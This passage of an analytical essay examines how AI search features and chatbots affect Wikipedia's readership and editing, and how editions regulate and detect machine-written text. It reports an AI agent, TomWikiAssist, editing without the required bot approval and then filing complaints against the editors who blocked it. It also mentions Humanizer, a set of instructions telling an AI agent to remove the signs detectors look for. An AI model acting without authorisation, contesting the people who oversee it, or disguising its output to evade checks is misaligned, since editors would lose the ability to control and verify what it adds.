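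English readership also seems to have been slipping before the launch, with articles losing about half a view a day relative to the other versions. This trend falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), but if it continued, it would explain roughly 70 of the 221 lost views. Repeating the calculation for the same dates a year earlier, before AI Overviews existed, would show how much of the difference is seasonal.

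However, even an accurate estimate for the whole English edition would understate the effect on people who saw the overviews, because many of the edition's readers live outside the United States and only some American searches produced an overview. If two fifths of English views came from the US, for example, a fall of 3.5% overall would mean a fall of almost 9% there.

The paper's results by topic need similar care because they are simple before-and-after changes in English views, with no adjustment for changes in other languages. Views fell by 19.6% for articles on culture and by 7.4% for science and technology. That difference would make sense if a short summary satisfies someone looking up an actor but not someone studying thermodynamics. It could also reflect fading interest in last winter's films.

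*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that AI Overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia from search engines by about 5%. Google disputes this metric.

### An experiment on individual searches

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of finding comparable languages. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 American desktop users in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure. The results are preliminary.

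Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 for people whose overviews the extension had removed. The share of searches with no such click rose from 54% to 72%. Where Google had no overview to show, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Over all searches, clicks fell 19%, from 0.64 to 0.52 per search.

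Google's reply would still be somewhat persuasive if overviews led people to search much more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of searches, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Total clicks are more informative because they include clicks from any extra searches. Over two weeks, ordinary users made about 16 clicks on the affected searches, and people without overviews made about 7.6 more. The people without overviews were also no less satisfied with Google.

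The experiment covers all websites, so its results need adjusting to estimate the effect on Wikipedia. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search engines supplied 48% of Wikipedia's human traffic in 2022. If overviews cut that search traffic by 19%, Wikipedia would lose about 9% of its human traffic. This estimate is crude because it applies the behaviour of American desktop users to the whole world. Wikipedia may also lose a larger share of its search traffic than the average site, because the first few results lost the most clicks and Wikipedia is often among them.

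A loss of this size is compatible with the much smaller estimate from 2024, when overviews were new and reached only part of the English edition's audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite audits from 2025 that found overviews on about 18% of searches, less than half the share in the 2026 experiment. Agarwal and Sen also assigned a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search. That group clicked through only 0.36 times per search, but so many participants dropped out or evaded AI Mode that the comparison is only suggestive.

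### Whether habits explain more than AI

Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, thinks AI is making an older problem worse. He says younger people scroll through short posts and videos instead of searching for articles, and the encyclopedia is losing its appeal as a format. He points out that the number of internet users grew by 83% between 2016 and 2025 while views of Wikimedia's sites fell by 9%.

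The comparison with internet growth is weak. A reader of the essay objected that counting new internet users in China, where the government blocks Wikipedia, doesn't help measure the site's appeal to people who can open it. Many other new users speak languages in which Wikipedia is still small. Henner's argument also needs figures by age, which he doesn't give.

His yearly figures are more useful. With 2016 set at 100, page views reached 103 in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, and dropped to 94 in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so AI chatbots can hardly have caused that drop. The end of the pandemic caused some of it, and some may be an artefact of measurement, since the Foundation began tracking unidentified bots separately only in 2021. Views rose to 98 in 2023, then fell to 97 in 2024 and 91 in 2025.

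Data on where readers come from do not settle the question, although people often use them as if they did. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that referrals from Google fell by 22% between 2022 and 2025, enough to explain nearly all of Wikipedia's loss of human traffic. But arrivals from search are the product of three things:

arrivals = number of searches × share of searches that show Wikipedia × share of those that lead to a click

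The change of habit that Henner describes would reduce the number of searches, whereas AI Overviews reduce the share of searches that lead to a click. Chatbots also reduce the number of searches, so their effect can't be distinguished from that of a change of habit in this data. Separating the causes would take the search engines' own records and surveys of where people of different ages now look things up.

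On current evidence, Henner is probably right about the long stagnation before 2023, but his view is less convincing for the faster decline since 2025. His explanation would require young people's habits to have changed abruptly in that period, whereas AI Overviews were spreading quickly and a randomised experiment shows that they cut clicks. The Foundation blames both generative AI and social media.

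### Whether fewer readers means fewer editors

404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Foundation's warning that fewer visits may bring fewer volunteers and donors. Besides recruiting fewer new editors, Wikipedia could lose existing ones, who may become discouraged if fewer people read their work, even when the same facts reach a larger audience through chatbots. *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) rightly cautions that page views are not the only measure of Wikipedia's impact, but editors cannot see the other kinds of impact.

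There is good evidence that an audience matters to editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite *Group size and incentives to contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011), which studied the Chinese government's 2005 block of Chinese Wikipedia. Contributors outside mainland China could still edit, but they cut their contributions by about 43% on average. The block took away fellow editors as well as readers, so losing readers alone would probably have a smaller effect.

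Henner's figures give a rough measure of recruitment. New registrations on Wikimedia's projects fell 29%, from 286,000 a month in 2021 to 202,000 in 2025, while page views fell by only 8%. Registrations per million page views therefore fell from about 18 to about 14. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in page views accounts for roughly a quarter of the decline in registrations, and the lower sign-up rate accounts for the rest.

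This suggests that winning back readers would solve only part of the problem. The lower rate may be partly due to the shift to phones, which made up 74% of the English edition's traffic in 2025, up from 68% in 2021. AI may also have taken away the readers most likely to sign up, but nobody has shown this. Registrations are an imperfect measure because many people who open an account never edit.

The amount of editing has hardly changed. Henner counts 21.6 million edits a month in 2021 and 21.4 million in 2025. He divides edits by new registrations, finds that the ratio has doubled since 2016, and concludes that a shrinking group is doing more of the work. The ratio is poor evidence for this, since fewer registrations would raise it even if the number of experienced editors stayed the same. A reader of Henner's essay also pointed out that Wikidata's tools often split one change into many edits.

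Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, compared popular English Wikipedia articles in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They asked GPT-3.5 to write an encyclopedia entry for each title and measured how closely its text resembled the real article. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate best should have lost the most readers and editors.

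Among articles up to six months old, those that resembled ChatGPT's version lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to those that did not. They also lost about seven edits a month, but this is significant only at the 10% level, and articles older than ten months showed no clear effect on editing. The loss of views is relative because views of the similar articles changed little after ChatGPT's release, while views of the dissimilar ones rose.

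The choice of new articles also makes the result hard to interpret. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and nearly all the articles in this comparison were created after that. ChatGPT could not have known much about a film or election that came later. A high similarity score may therefore mean the subject was predictable, like an annual sports tournament, and such subjects may attract different readers for other reasons. Lyu and colleagues add that editors may react more slowly than readers, which a one-year study would miss.

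### A smaller group running the place

Editing articles is only part of the work of running Wikipedia. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied almost 25 years of English Wikipedia's edit history, up to July 2025, and separated edits to articles from edits to discussion pages, policy pages and the pages where editors debate policy. They excluded bots and unregistered editors.

The number of people editing articles each month has fallen by 69% since the site's early peak, and the number of edits to articles by 55%. Participation in running the site has fallen further. The share of active editors who took part in policy pages fell from about 10% at the peak to 3.5% by June 2025, and the share who took part in policy debates fell from about 7% to 0.8%. Editors have also become more specialised and move less often between writing articles and other work within a session.

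Reeves and colleagues describe a shrinking core of editors doing a growing share of governance work. Their detailed results support this for policy debates, where the most active 1% of participants now make a larger share of the edits, but not for the policy pages themselves, where that group's share has not grown. Even so, few people are left to settle disputes and write new rules, while machine-written text is creating more disputes and a need for more rules, so a handful of resignations could do serious damage.

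Most of this decline happened long before ChatGPT, and Reeves and colleagues found little sign that language models changed the trend. After ChatGPT's release, edits to policy pages were 22% lower relative to article edits, and edits to policy debates were 25% lower, but the later trends barely differed. They interpret the drops as an immediate shock. But their model for immediate changes assumes that all types of page share the same underlying trend, so the long decline in governance work could easily appear in the results as a sudden drop.

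The study uses article editing as its baseline, so it cannot show whether AI reduced article editing. If ChatGPT had cut every kind of editing by 20%, the comparison would show no effect. The results are therefore reassuring only about the balance between writing and governance, not about the total amount of either.

### Why Stack Overflow fell so much faster

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that the monthly number then fell by over 75% as AI coding tools spread from late 2022. By early 2025 it was back to the level of 2008, when the site opened.

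AI clearly caused much of this loss. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT was then less able to answer. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The paper treats this as a lower bound on ChatGPT's effect.

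Stack Overflow seems to have lost good questions as well as the trivial or repeated ones that make work for its volunteers. Users' ratings of the posts did not change significantly, and experienced users cut back about as much as newer ones.

Tarkowski and Valdelli warn that Wikipedia and other commons will follow the same path as Stack Overflow unless they act. The comparison has an important weakness, because chatbots reduce contributions to Stack Overflow more directly than to Wikipedia. Asking a question on Stack Overflow is itself a contribution, so the public record loses a question whenever a programmer asks a chatbot instead. Someone who asks a chatbot for the chemist's birth year takes nothing directly from Wikipedia, since most people who look up a date would never have edited the article. Wikipedia loses only the few who would have become editors, and its experienced volunteers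 can make up for their absence for years.

That delay makes the loss hard to detect, but the staggered release of AI Overviews could help reveal it. The feature reached all US users in May 2024, six more countries in August and over 100 countries and territories in October. The Foundation could compare how many people in each country made their first edit before and after those dates, and how many of them were still editing a year later. If recruitment dropped first in the United States and then in other countries in the order they received the feature, lost visits would be a more likely cause than a general change in habits.

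## Deciding which machine-written contributions to allow

A language edition with too few editors could have language models write some of its text, but checking that text may take volunteers more time than the models save. Each edition decides for itself how much machine-written text to accept.

The simplest choice is to have no special rule. Existing rules already require every sentence to be verifiable and neutral, so an editor can remove an unsupported claim without proving that a chatbot wrote it. But the ordinary procedures assume writing takes effort. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal "social contract", in which editors put serious work into what they add so that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's article leaves that work to the reviewer.

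A community can also require contributors to disclose their use of language models. A proposed policy for the English Wikipedia, which never won consensus, would have required editors to name the model they used and check its output by hand, including the references. Anyone could have removed text that broke the rule. Disclosure shows reviewers which text to check, but careless users are probably the least likely to disclose, and honest users attract the extra scrutiny.

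English, German and Ukrainian Wikipedia have adopted bans on machine-written contributions, with exceptions. Such a ban lets reviewers reject a machine-written article without examining every sentence, but it also excludes accurate text and gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI. Korean Wikipedia has tried an approved tool. If such a tool labels its own edits, reviewers don't have to rely on contributors to disclose them, but somebody has to build the tool, pay for it and keep up with its output.

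### How English Wikipedia arrived at a ban

Deleting an article on English Wikipedia normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, editors allowed administrators to skip the discussion for machine-written pages that no human had reviewed. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the reasoning: people can now generate bogus articles quickly, so editors need a way to delete them just as quickly. According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, a page qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

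- The text contains a chatbot's remarks to its user. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the examples "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and "Up to my last training update". Anyone who left such a phrase in evidently didn't proofread the page.
- The citations are plainly bogus. They lead to papers that do not exist, or to real research on something unrelated, such as a study of beetles in an article on computer science.

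*How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* points out that a sign such as curly quotation marks or frequent use of the word "breathtaking" is not enough on its own to justify deletion under the rule editors call G15. The rule therefore catches people who barely looked at what they submitted. Someone can get past it by deleting the chatbot's greeting and the invented references, or by adding machine-written paragraphs to an existing article.

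Wikipedia editors had tried since 2023 to agree on a fuller policy. On 24 November 2025 they adopted a guideline with a single point, that language models should not generate new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* called the guideline "intentionally very spartan". It did not cover additions to existing articles, and editors could disagree about whether an article that a chatbot wrote from an editor's outline was generated "from scratch". *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw the guideline as a placeholder.

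In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia. It was an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. The agent had written articles on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and scalable oversight when an editor called SecretSpectre became suspicious and contacted it. According to ForkLog, the agent immediately replied that it was an AI. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account because it lacked the approval Wikipedia requires for bots.

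The agent later filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. It also published blog posts about the block, and 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its defence that its edits "cited verifiable sources". That may well be true, but the block did not depend on the quality of the articles. Gizmodo found that editors discussed at length how to handle the account, although the existing bot rule was enough to stop the agent. The rule was easy to apply because the agent identified itself. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a human editor with a chatbot.

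Lebleu had also proposed a stronger guideline, which editors accepted on 20 March. Gadget Review's *Wikipedia Editors Fire Back at AI Slop with AI-Generated Content Ban* gives the vote as 44 to 2, and Quartz as 40 to 2. By either count, about one in a thousand of the edition's regular editors voted. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* attributes the change partly to a growing number of complaints about language models, which were overwhelming editors.

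Wikipedia's guideline now bars editors from using a large language model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for suggestions on their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know the source language well enough to check the result.

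The copyediting exception seems to have narrowed within days. On 23 March Adair quoted it as covering "refinements", but the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (27 March 2026) covers only "basic copyedits". The difference matters because refining a sentence can change its claim. If the chemist's biography says she was "probably born in 1817" and a model shortens this to "born in 1817", the source no longer supports the sentence.

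### Where the German and Ukrainian rules differ

| Edition | Adopted | Help with an editor's own text | Translation from another Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | February 2026 | Spelling and grammar only | Allowed after a full check for accuracy |
| English | March 2026 | Basic copyedits, after review | Allowed if the editor can check the source language |
| Ukrainian | May 2026 | Proofreading | Allowed if the editor knows both languages and checks carefully |

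The German ban is the broadest of the three. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* reports that it extends to discussion pages, which even some supporters thought excessive. Editors also may not cite outside texts that are recognisably AI-generated. Before the vote, heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* warned that the proposal could exclude reputable journals that let researchers use language models openly. Applying the ban consistently to such journals would deprive the encyclopedia of good sources.

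The German vote was also much closer, at 208 to 108. Several opponents argued that such a large change should need a two-thirds majority, which it missed by three votes. Still, nearly seven times as many people voted as in the English decision, so the German rule arguably has the stronger mandate.

Ukrainian Wikipedia editors adopted nearly the same rule as the English edition. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), editors may still use a model for tasks that produce no article text, such as looking for reliable sources. Whoever adds the material is responsible for it.

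All three editions exempt translation, with good reason: another community has already reviewed the original, and a bilingual editor can compare the two versions line by line. But translation is also the exception most likely to produce text in bulk. VladimirPF (2025) recounts in *Using AI on the Russian Wikipedia* that during that edition's first serious discussion of generative models, in February 2023, one editor feared they might be an even worse problem than automatic translations already were.

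### The Foundation's plans for AI

The Wikimedia Foundation published an AI strategy for editors in April 2025, under the motto "Humans First". heise online's *For Support* lists the strategy's main uses for AI: automating tedious moderation work, helping editors find information, translating, and guiding new volunteers. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), the strategy also favours open models over proprietary ones.

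The German ban is mostly compatible with this strategy, although The Decoder presents it as a break. German editors may still use AI to do research and find errors, and the Foundation has decided against using AI to generate content, as Bjork-James (2026) explains in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder and a Foundation board member, similarly told AFP in June 2026 that AI could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but that he would not trust it to edit articles directly, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*.

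In June 2025 the Foundation began a trial of machine-written article summaries for readers, then paused it within days because editors objected strongly. A rule about what editors may contribute would not have settled that dispute, because the text would have come from the site's own software. A community that wants to control machine-written text therefore also needs an agreement with its host about what the software may show readers.

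### What happened when Korean Wikipedia built its own tool

Small Wikipedia editions have the most to gain from machine-written text but the least capacity to check it. Wikimedia Deutschland quotes Pavanaja, who edits Wikipedia in Kannada, a language of southern India. He called AI-assisted writing a "game changer" but warned that fact-checking takes a lot of time. The Greenlandic edition has closed after a flood of faulty machine translations.

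Korean Wikipedia provides the best evidence on a controlled alternative. One of its editors told Song and colleagues that the edition has about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Korean-language sources are relatively scarce, so the edition relies heavily on translation from English. The Wikimedia Foundation has offered a translation tool since 2014, but some editors found its Korean so poor that they preferred to translate from scratch.

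WikiVault, which became available in spring 2025, automates the repetitive parts of the job. An editor picks an English article, and the program finds the Korean counterparts of its links and templates. A language model translates the text, the program repairs the formatting, and the editor compares the two versions side by side before publishing. WikiVault can also draft an article from web sources, but translation made up about 99% of its use. One editor asked it for a draft on gochujang-jjigae, a Korean stew, and got text based on blogs and columns that Wikipedia would not accept as sources, so the editor had to start the search for sources over.

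In the first ten months, only 55 editors used the tool, about 0.1% of everyone who edited Korean Wikipedia. They used it to create 7,607 articles, 11.1% of all new ones, and the tool accounted for 27.0% of added content, measured in bytes. Each week, 10 to 20 users created roughly 180 new articles with it. Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried it.

Song and colleagues also report that pages edited with WikiVault received 36.6% of page views. This figure is best ignored for now because it is based on a total of 8.8 million views in ten months. That is fewer than 30,000 a day, which looks far too low for an edition with hundreds of thousands of articles.

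The tool's users had very different ideas of what reviewing a translation meant. One compared the English original with both WikiVault's version and Google Translate's. Another usually published immediately and added the review to a personal to-do list. A third saw little need for extensive review because the output was hard to distinguish from their own translations. One interviewee counted 3,366 articles still in the category for unreviewed translations.

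Editors created a separate category for WikiVault's output and formed a team to work through it. One user, who feared that the backlog would lead to a complete ban on AI, proposed limiting how many translations each person could make in a day. The community introduced a daily limit on 23 February 2026. The study's data end that day, so they cannot show whether the limit worked.

WikiVault also imported English Wikipedia's editorial judgements. An administrator explained that English articles may call an athlete "one of the world's best" if a source does, whereas Korean editors tend to see this as a breach of neutrality. The administrator also had to correct Central Asian names that the English edition spelled in a Russian style, and noticed more editors treating English layouts and conventions as the correct ones.

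Users trusted the English references too, partly because Korean libraries often lacked the cited books. So a wrong birth year with a credible-looking footnote would probably enter the Korean edition unchecked.

The imports did not visibly displace local work. The amount of text added to articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly stable, and editors organised an event to write about local subjects in response to the tool. One interviewee thought reviewers had begun to expect something distinctively Korean from a "Featured Article", the edition's highest grade. But so few people used WikiVault that these results are weak evidence of what would happen if hundreds did.

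### How much the matched comparisons can show

Song and colleagues ran two comparisons to see what happened to articles after someone edited them with WikiVault. In the first, they matched each of 1,767 existing articles edited with the tool to one that no one had edited with it. The pairs were similar in length, subject, page views and editing activity during the four weeks before the edit. In the week after it, the articles edited with WikiVault were 8.2 percentage points more likely than their matches to get another human edit, and 5.4 points more likely to have some text removed. Both differences faded within about four weeks.

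This fits the interviewees' accounts of extra reviewing. But the comparison does not separate translators' later edits from other people's, so some of the "review" may be translators finishing their own work.

Treated articles were 9.1 times as long as their partners in the week of the edit, relative to the week before, but only 2.6 times as long four weeks later. Such a large drop is odd because removals of text look too rare to explain it.

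The second comparison paired 4,360 new WikiVault articles with other articles from the same week on the same broad subject. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and 65% longer after twelve weeks, but they received barely more edits than the others after the week they were created. If later editing is a fair sign of checking, each paragraph of the WikiVault articles was checked less.

This second comparison is weaker because new articles have no history to match on, and the pairing doesn't account for who wrote them. WikiVault's users were mostly veterans, who might have written longer articles anyway. The comparison also includes only articles with complete data for twelve weeks, which probably leaves out those that administrators deleted early.

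Song and colleagues show that the tool produced a lot of text and that much of it survived, but the most important gap in their study is that they did not check whether the translations were accurate or whether the sources supported them. They interviewed ten people, all users of the tool, so editors who avoided it hardly appear. The study is also not fully independent, because its co-author Ted Yoo appears with the username ykhwong, which Wikimedia Deutschland gives as the name of WikiVault's inventor.

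Song and colleagues conclude that three conditions helped the community learn from the experiment:

- *Legitimacy*: a member of the community built the tool, for a job the community already considered important.
- *Limitations*: editors had to find WikiVault in their settings and switch it on, which its developers intended as a hurdle.
- *Legibility*: the software tagged every WikiVault edit automatically, so anyone could count the edits and find the unreviewed articles. Users could technically bypass the tag.

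These conditions are sensible, but they come from a single case that was messier than the list suggests. WikiVault's developers did not announce the tool while building it because they expected an exhausting argument about AI. They planned to release it and withdraw it if the response was bad. Wikipedia's rules allowed this, but some of the tool's legitimacy must have come from how it performed after release. The opt-in setting did not prevent the backlog, because even a few experienced users could produce more than everyone else could review.

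Being able to identify the tool's translations probably mattered most. Without the tags, editors could not have shown how many poor translations came from one tool or designed a limit to match. The Foundation's summary trial suggests that legitimacy matters too, since editors rejected that project before they had any results to judge.

### Whether a ban can be enforced

German critics objected that their edition could not enforce its rule, and one wrote during the vote that "without detection methods and procedures, it's not enforceable". The rules partly reflect this difficulty. German editors may impose blocks only on very clear evidence, and under the English guideline, style alone does not justify sanctions because some people naturally write like a language model. Detection software makes too many mistakes to settle whether a text was machine-written.

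A ban may also make honest people keep quiet about using AI. One opponent of the English guideline said it rewarded lying about AI use, according to The Slop, a site that describes itself as an AI newsroom and so needs some caution. The guideline does create that incentive, because an editor who admits to using a chatbot can lose the text, while one who says nothing will often keep it. When editors hide their AI use, the community also lacks the kind of records that let Korean editors see and respond to their backlog.

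Supporters of a ban can reply that it doesn't need to catch everyone, because it changes who has to do the checking. For example, English Wikipedia's editors later adopted a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Once they have established that someone has a history of using AI, they may revert that person's additions without reviewing each one. If that person is the only significant author of an article, they can propose it for deletion, and an administrator may delete it after five days if nobody objects.

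The guideline allows removal only if the person who made the edits is inactive, blocked for AI use, or willing to have them cleaned up, or if editors agree on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely machine-written. Anyone can restore the text, but they then take responsibility for it and must check all of its content and sources.

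Suppose an editor has added 200 machine-written paragraphs, and checking each takes half an hour. Under the ordinary rules, volunteers face 100 hours of work before they know what to keep. Presumptive removal lets them delete everything in an afternoon, and anyone who thinks a paragraph is worth saving can spend half an hour checking it. Some true statements will be lost because nobody checks them. For an encyclopedia that AI models copy from, losing those is usually better than leaving false ones in place.

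The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to establish the history of AI use. A person who uses a chatbot occasionally, hides it and checks every source will probably never be caught, but does little harm. People who check badly and believe they have checked well are a bigger problem. One supporter of the English ban, whom The Slop also quotes, thought this described nearly everyone who uses these tools. If so, a rule that only tells people to check the output will not achieve much.

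A community could also prohibit machine-written text in general but allow one translation tool whose output is tagged, with a daily limit based on how many articles its reviewers can check. It would be wise to set that limit at the start. Korean Wikipedia set its own only after thousands of translations were waiting for review.

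## Finding and removing machine-written text

Korean editors could count WikiVault's translations because the software tagged every one. Most machine-written text arrives without a tag, so people have to spot it. On English Wikipedia, much of that work falls to a volunteer group called WikiProject AI Cleanup. Lebleu, who later proposed the edition's ban, helped found the group in 2023.

### From suspicion to removal

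The group began with a chat among editors who had come across odd articles with the same features: phrases such as "stands as a testament", a concluding section, and sometimes a heading with a question about why the subject was important. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview Lebleu gave to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes these signs of early ChatGPT as easy to spot. By 2025 the useful signs were in sentence structure, such as examples that always come in threes and contrasts of the form "not only X but Y".

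Wikipedia volunteers list common signs of AI writing in a guide, which is advice rather than policy. People's own writing can show the same signs, and FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the guide's assurance that "No one is taking your em-dashes away". The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the guide recommends looking for several signs together.

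A public list of signs also helps anyone who wants to hide them. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites Humanizer, a set of instructions telling an AI agent to remove the guide's patterns from a text. By 3 November 2026, more than 63,400 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. The signs are therefore most useful for detecting machine-written text from people who don't know about them.

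Editors also look at the account that posted the text. Someone who posts five articles of several thousand words within five minutes probably did not write them. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that volunteers can use WikiBlame to find who added a passage, then check that person's other recent additions. They should talk to the person first, and if they are unsure, simply ask. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide also provides four levels of warning for people who keep adding such text.

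Some volunteers then run the text through a detector, a program that estimates the probability that a language model wrote it. Even the highest score is not a valid reason for speedy deletion.

Checking the cited sources is slower but much more useful. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* had machine-written paragraphs that cited German and French works. Both works existed, but neither was about the beetle, and the French one described a different organism. Citations that don't support the text are enough reason to remove the paragraphs, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

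What happens next depends on how much is worth saving:

- If a reference does not exist, editors remove it along with the content it was meant to support.
- If the subject deserves an article but the text is bad, they rewrite it or cut it down to a stub of a few sentences.
- They can move an article less than 90 days old to draft status, where its author can repair it out of most readers' sight.
- If nothing is worth keeping, they propose deletion, by the fast route only where the evidence is unmistakable.

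They must rule out innocent explanations, such as a typing error or a dead link, before using the fast route, and one bad citation is not enough. The page's creator can object before an administrator decides and ask for a review afterwards. Other editions have much less in place. Chinese Wikipedia's AI cleanup page dates from 29 September 2026 and was still a placeholder in late October.

The Wikimedia Foundation also tries to catch some machine-written text before publication. Text copied from a chatbot often carries hidden formatting code, and since 24 September 2026 the English edition's visual editor has checked for it by default. If the editor finds the code in a long enough passage, it asks the contributor to remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. Chatbot text can easily get past this check. A tester on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public bug tracker, found that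 ordinary pasting on a phone did not trigger it. An earlier investigation there had concluded that the code was an unreliable signal because chatbot companies would probably keep changing it.

### How much of Wikipedia is machine-written

The first widely cited estimate came from Brooks and colleagues, whose work Bayer (2024) reviews in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024, setting each detector to flag no more than 1% of articles written before chatbots were common. The detectors flagged as many as 5% of the new articles. The researchers meant this as a lower bound, because nobody knew how much machine-written text the detectors had missed.

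More recent estimates are several times higher. In October 2026, *IEEE Spectrum* reported that Pangram, a commercial detector, had flagged about 20% of new English articles and drafts from late 2025, and 15 to 16% from early 2026. Many drafts never become articles, so comparing these figures with the earlier ones does not measure growth since 2024.

The English edition's March ban came too late to explain much of the fall after 2025, but the November guideline may have discouraged some people. Speedy deletion may also have removed pages before anyone counted them, or contributors may have learned to disguise their text. Disguised text alone could account for the whole fall. Suppose Pangram caught 90% of machine-written text in late 2025 and wrongly flagged 2% of human text. A reading of 20% would then mean that about 20.5% of pages were machine-written. If that share stayed the same but the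 detector's catch rate dropped to 70%, the reading would fall to 16%.

There is some evidence that guidance can reduce AI use. In mid-2025, Wiki Education, a US nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, began stepping in when students' work was flagged. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reports that the flagged share has fallen every term since. But those students, unlike most Wikipedia editors, have instructors and grades, and they too may be disguising AI text. To find the cause of the wider fall, someone would need to run one version of the detector on all the pages from both periods, including deleted ones, and check by hand a sample of those it did not flag.

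Wikipedia may still have less machine-written text than the rest of the web. According to FlowingData, the Pew Research Center used a related detector, Open Pangram, to study almost half a million English web pages. The detector flagged 9% of all pages in a random sample, and about a third of those that went live after ChatGPT's release.

### Detectors on realistic editing tasks

Detectors have mostly been tested on articles that a model wrote from a one-line request, which is an easy test. Editors use models for narrower jobs, and the results look more like human writing. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) built a test from such jobs in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. For each job and language, they took 2,700 human texts from Wikipedia and had six language models produce their own versions, for a total of 152,910 machine-written texts.

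They first tested four ready-made detectors on English text by GPT-4o. All four were more than 93% accurate on whole articles generated from a one-line request, but only 47% to 73% accurate on the editing tasks. Half the texts were written by humans, so random guessing would score 50%.

They then tested nine detectors on all six models' output, after adjusting or training them for each job. Two of them show the range of results in English:

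| Job given to the language model | Binoculars, adjusted threshold only | mDeBERTa, trained on the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Write the first paragraph of a section | 57.8% | 89.0% |
| Continue a paragraph that a person began | 52.1% | 86.2% |
| Summarise an article as its introduction | 60.4% | 90.4% |
| Make a biased paragraph neutral | 57.1% | 80.6% |
| Make a biased sentence neutral | 51.9% | 63.4% |

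Binoculars, one of the two detectors used for the 5% estimate, would probably have caught whole articles generated from a low-effort prompt but missed most paragraphs that a model had added to someone else's work.

Training improves detectors a great deal, but only with the right examples. A detector trained on one-line requests scored at most 73.3% on the English editing tasks, apparently because it had learned to rely on superficial marks such as the symbols around section headings. Detectors trained on one editing task also did poorly on the others, which is a problem because a reviewer doesn't know which task the model did.

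Quaremba and colleagues conclude that most detectors are too unreliable for automatic use on a site like Wikipedia. That seems right for the detectors they tested. But they did not test Pangram, the six language models they used are now old, and they left out translation, which English Wikipedia allows.

The evidence on Pangram is better, though more limited than it looks. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the organization's technology chief, Sage Ross, ran years of student work through the detector and got no hits from before ChatGPT's release. This suggests that Pangram rarely flags human text, but how rarely depends on the sample size. No hits in 500 articles, for example, would still be compatible with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. The students are also not typical of everyone who writes for Wikipedia. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las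 Vergnas, 2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference sections from its scope. A flag on a translated article is therefore weak evidence that anybody broke a rule.

### Why the same detector can be right 89% or 31% of the time

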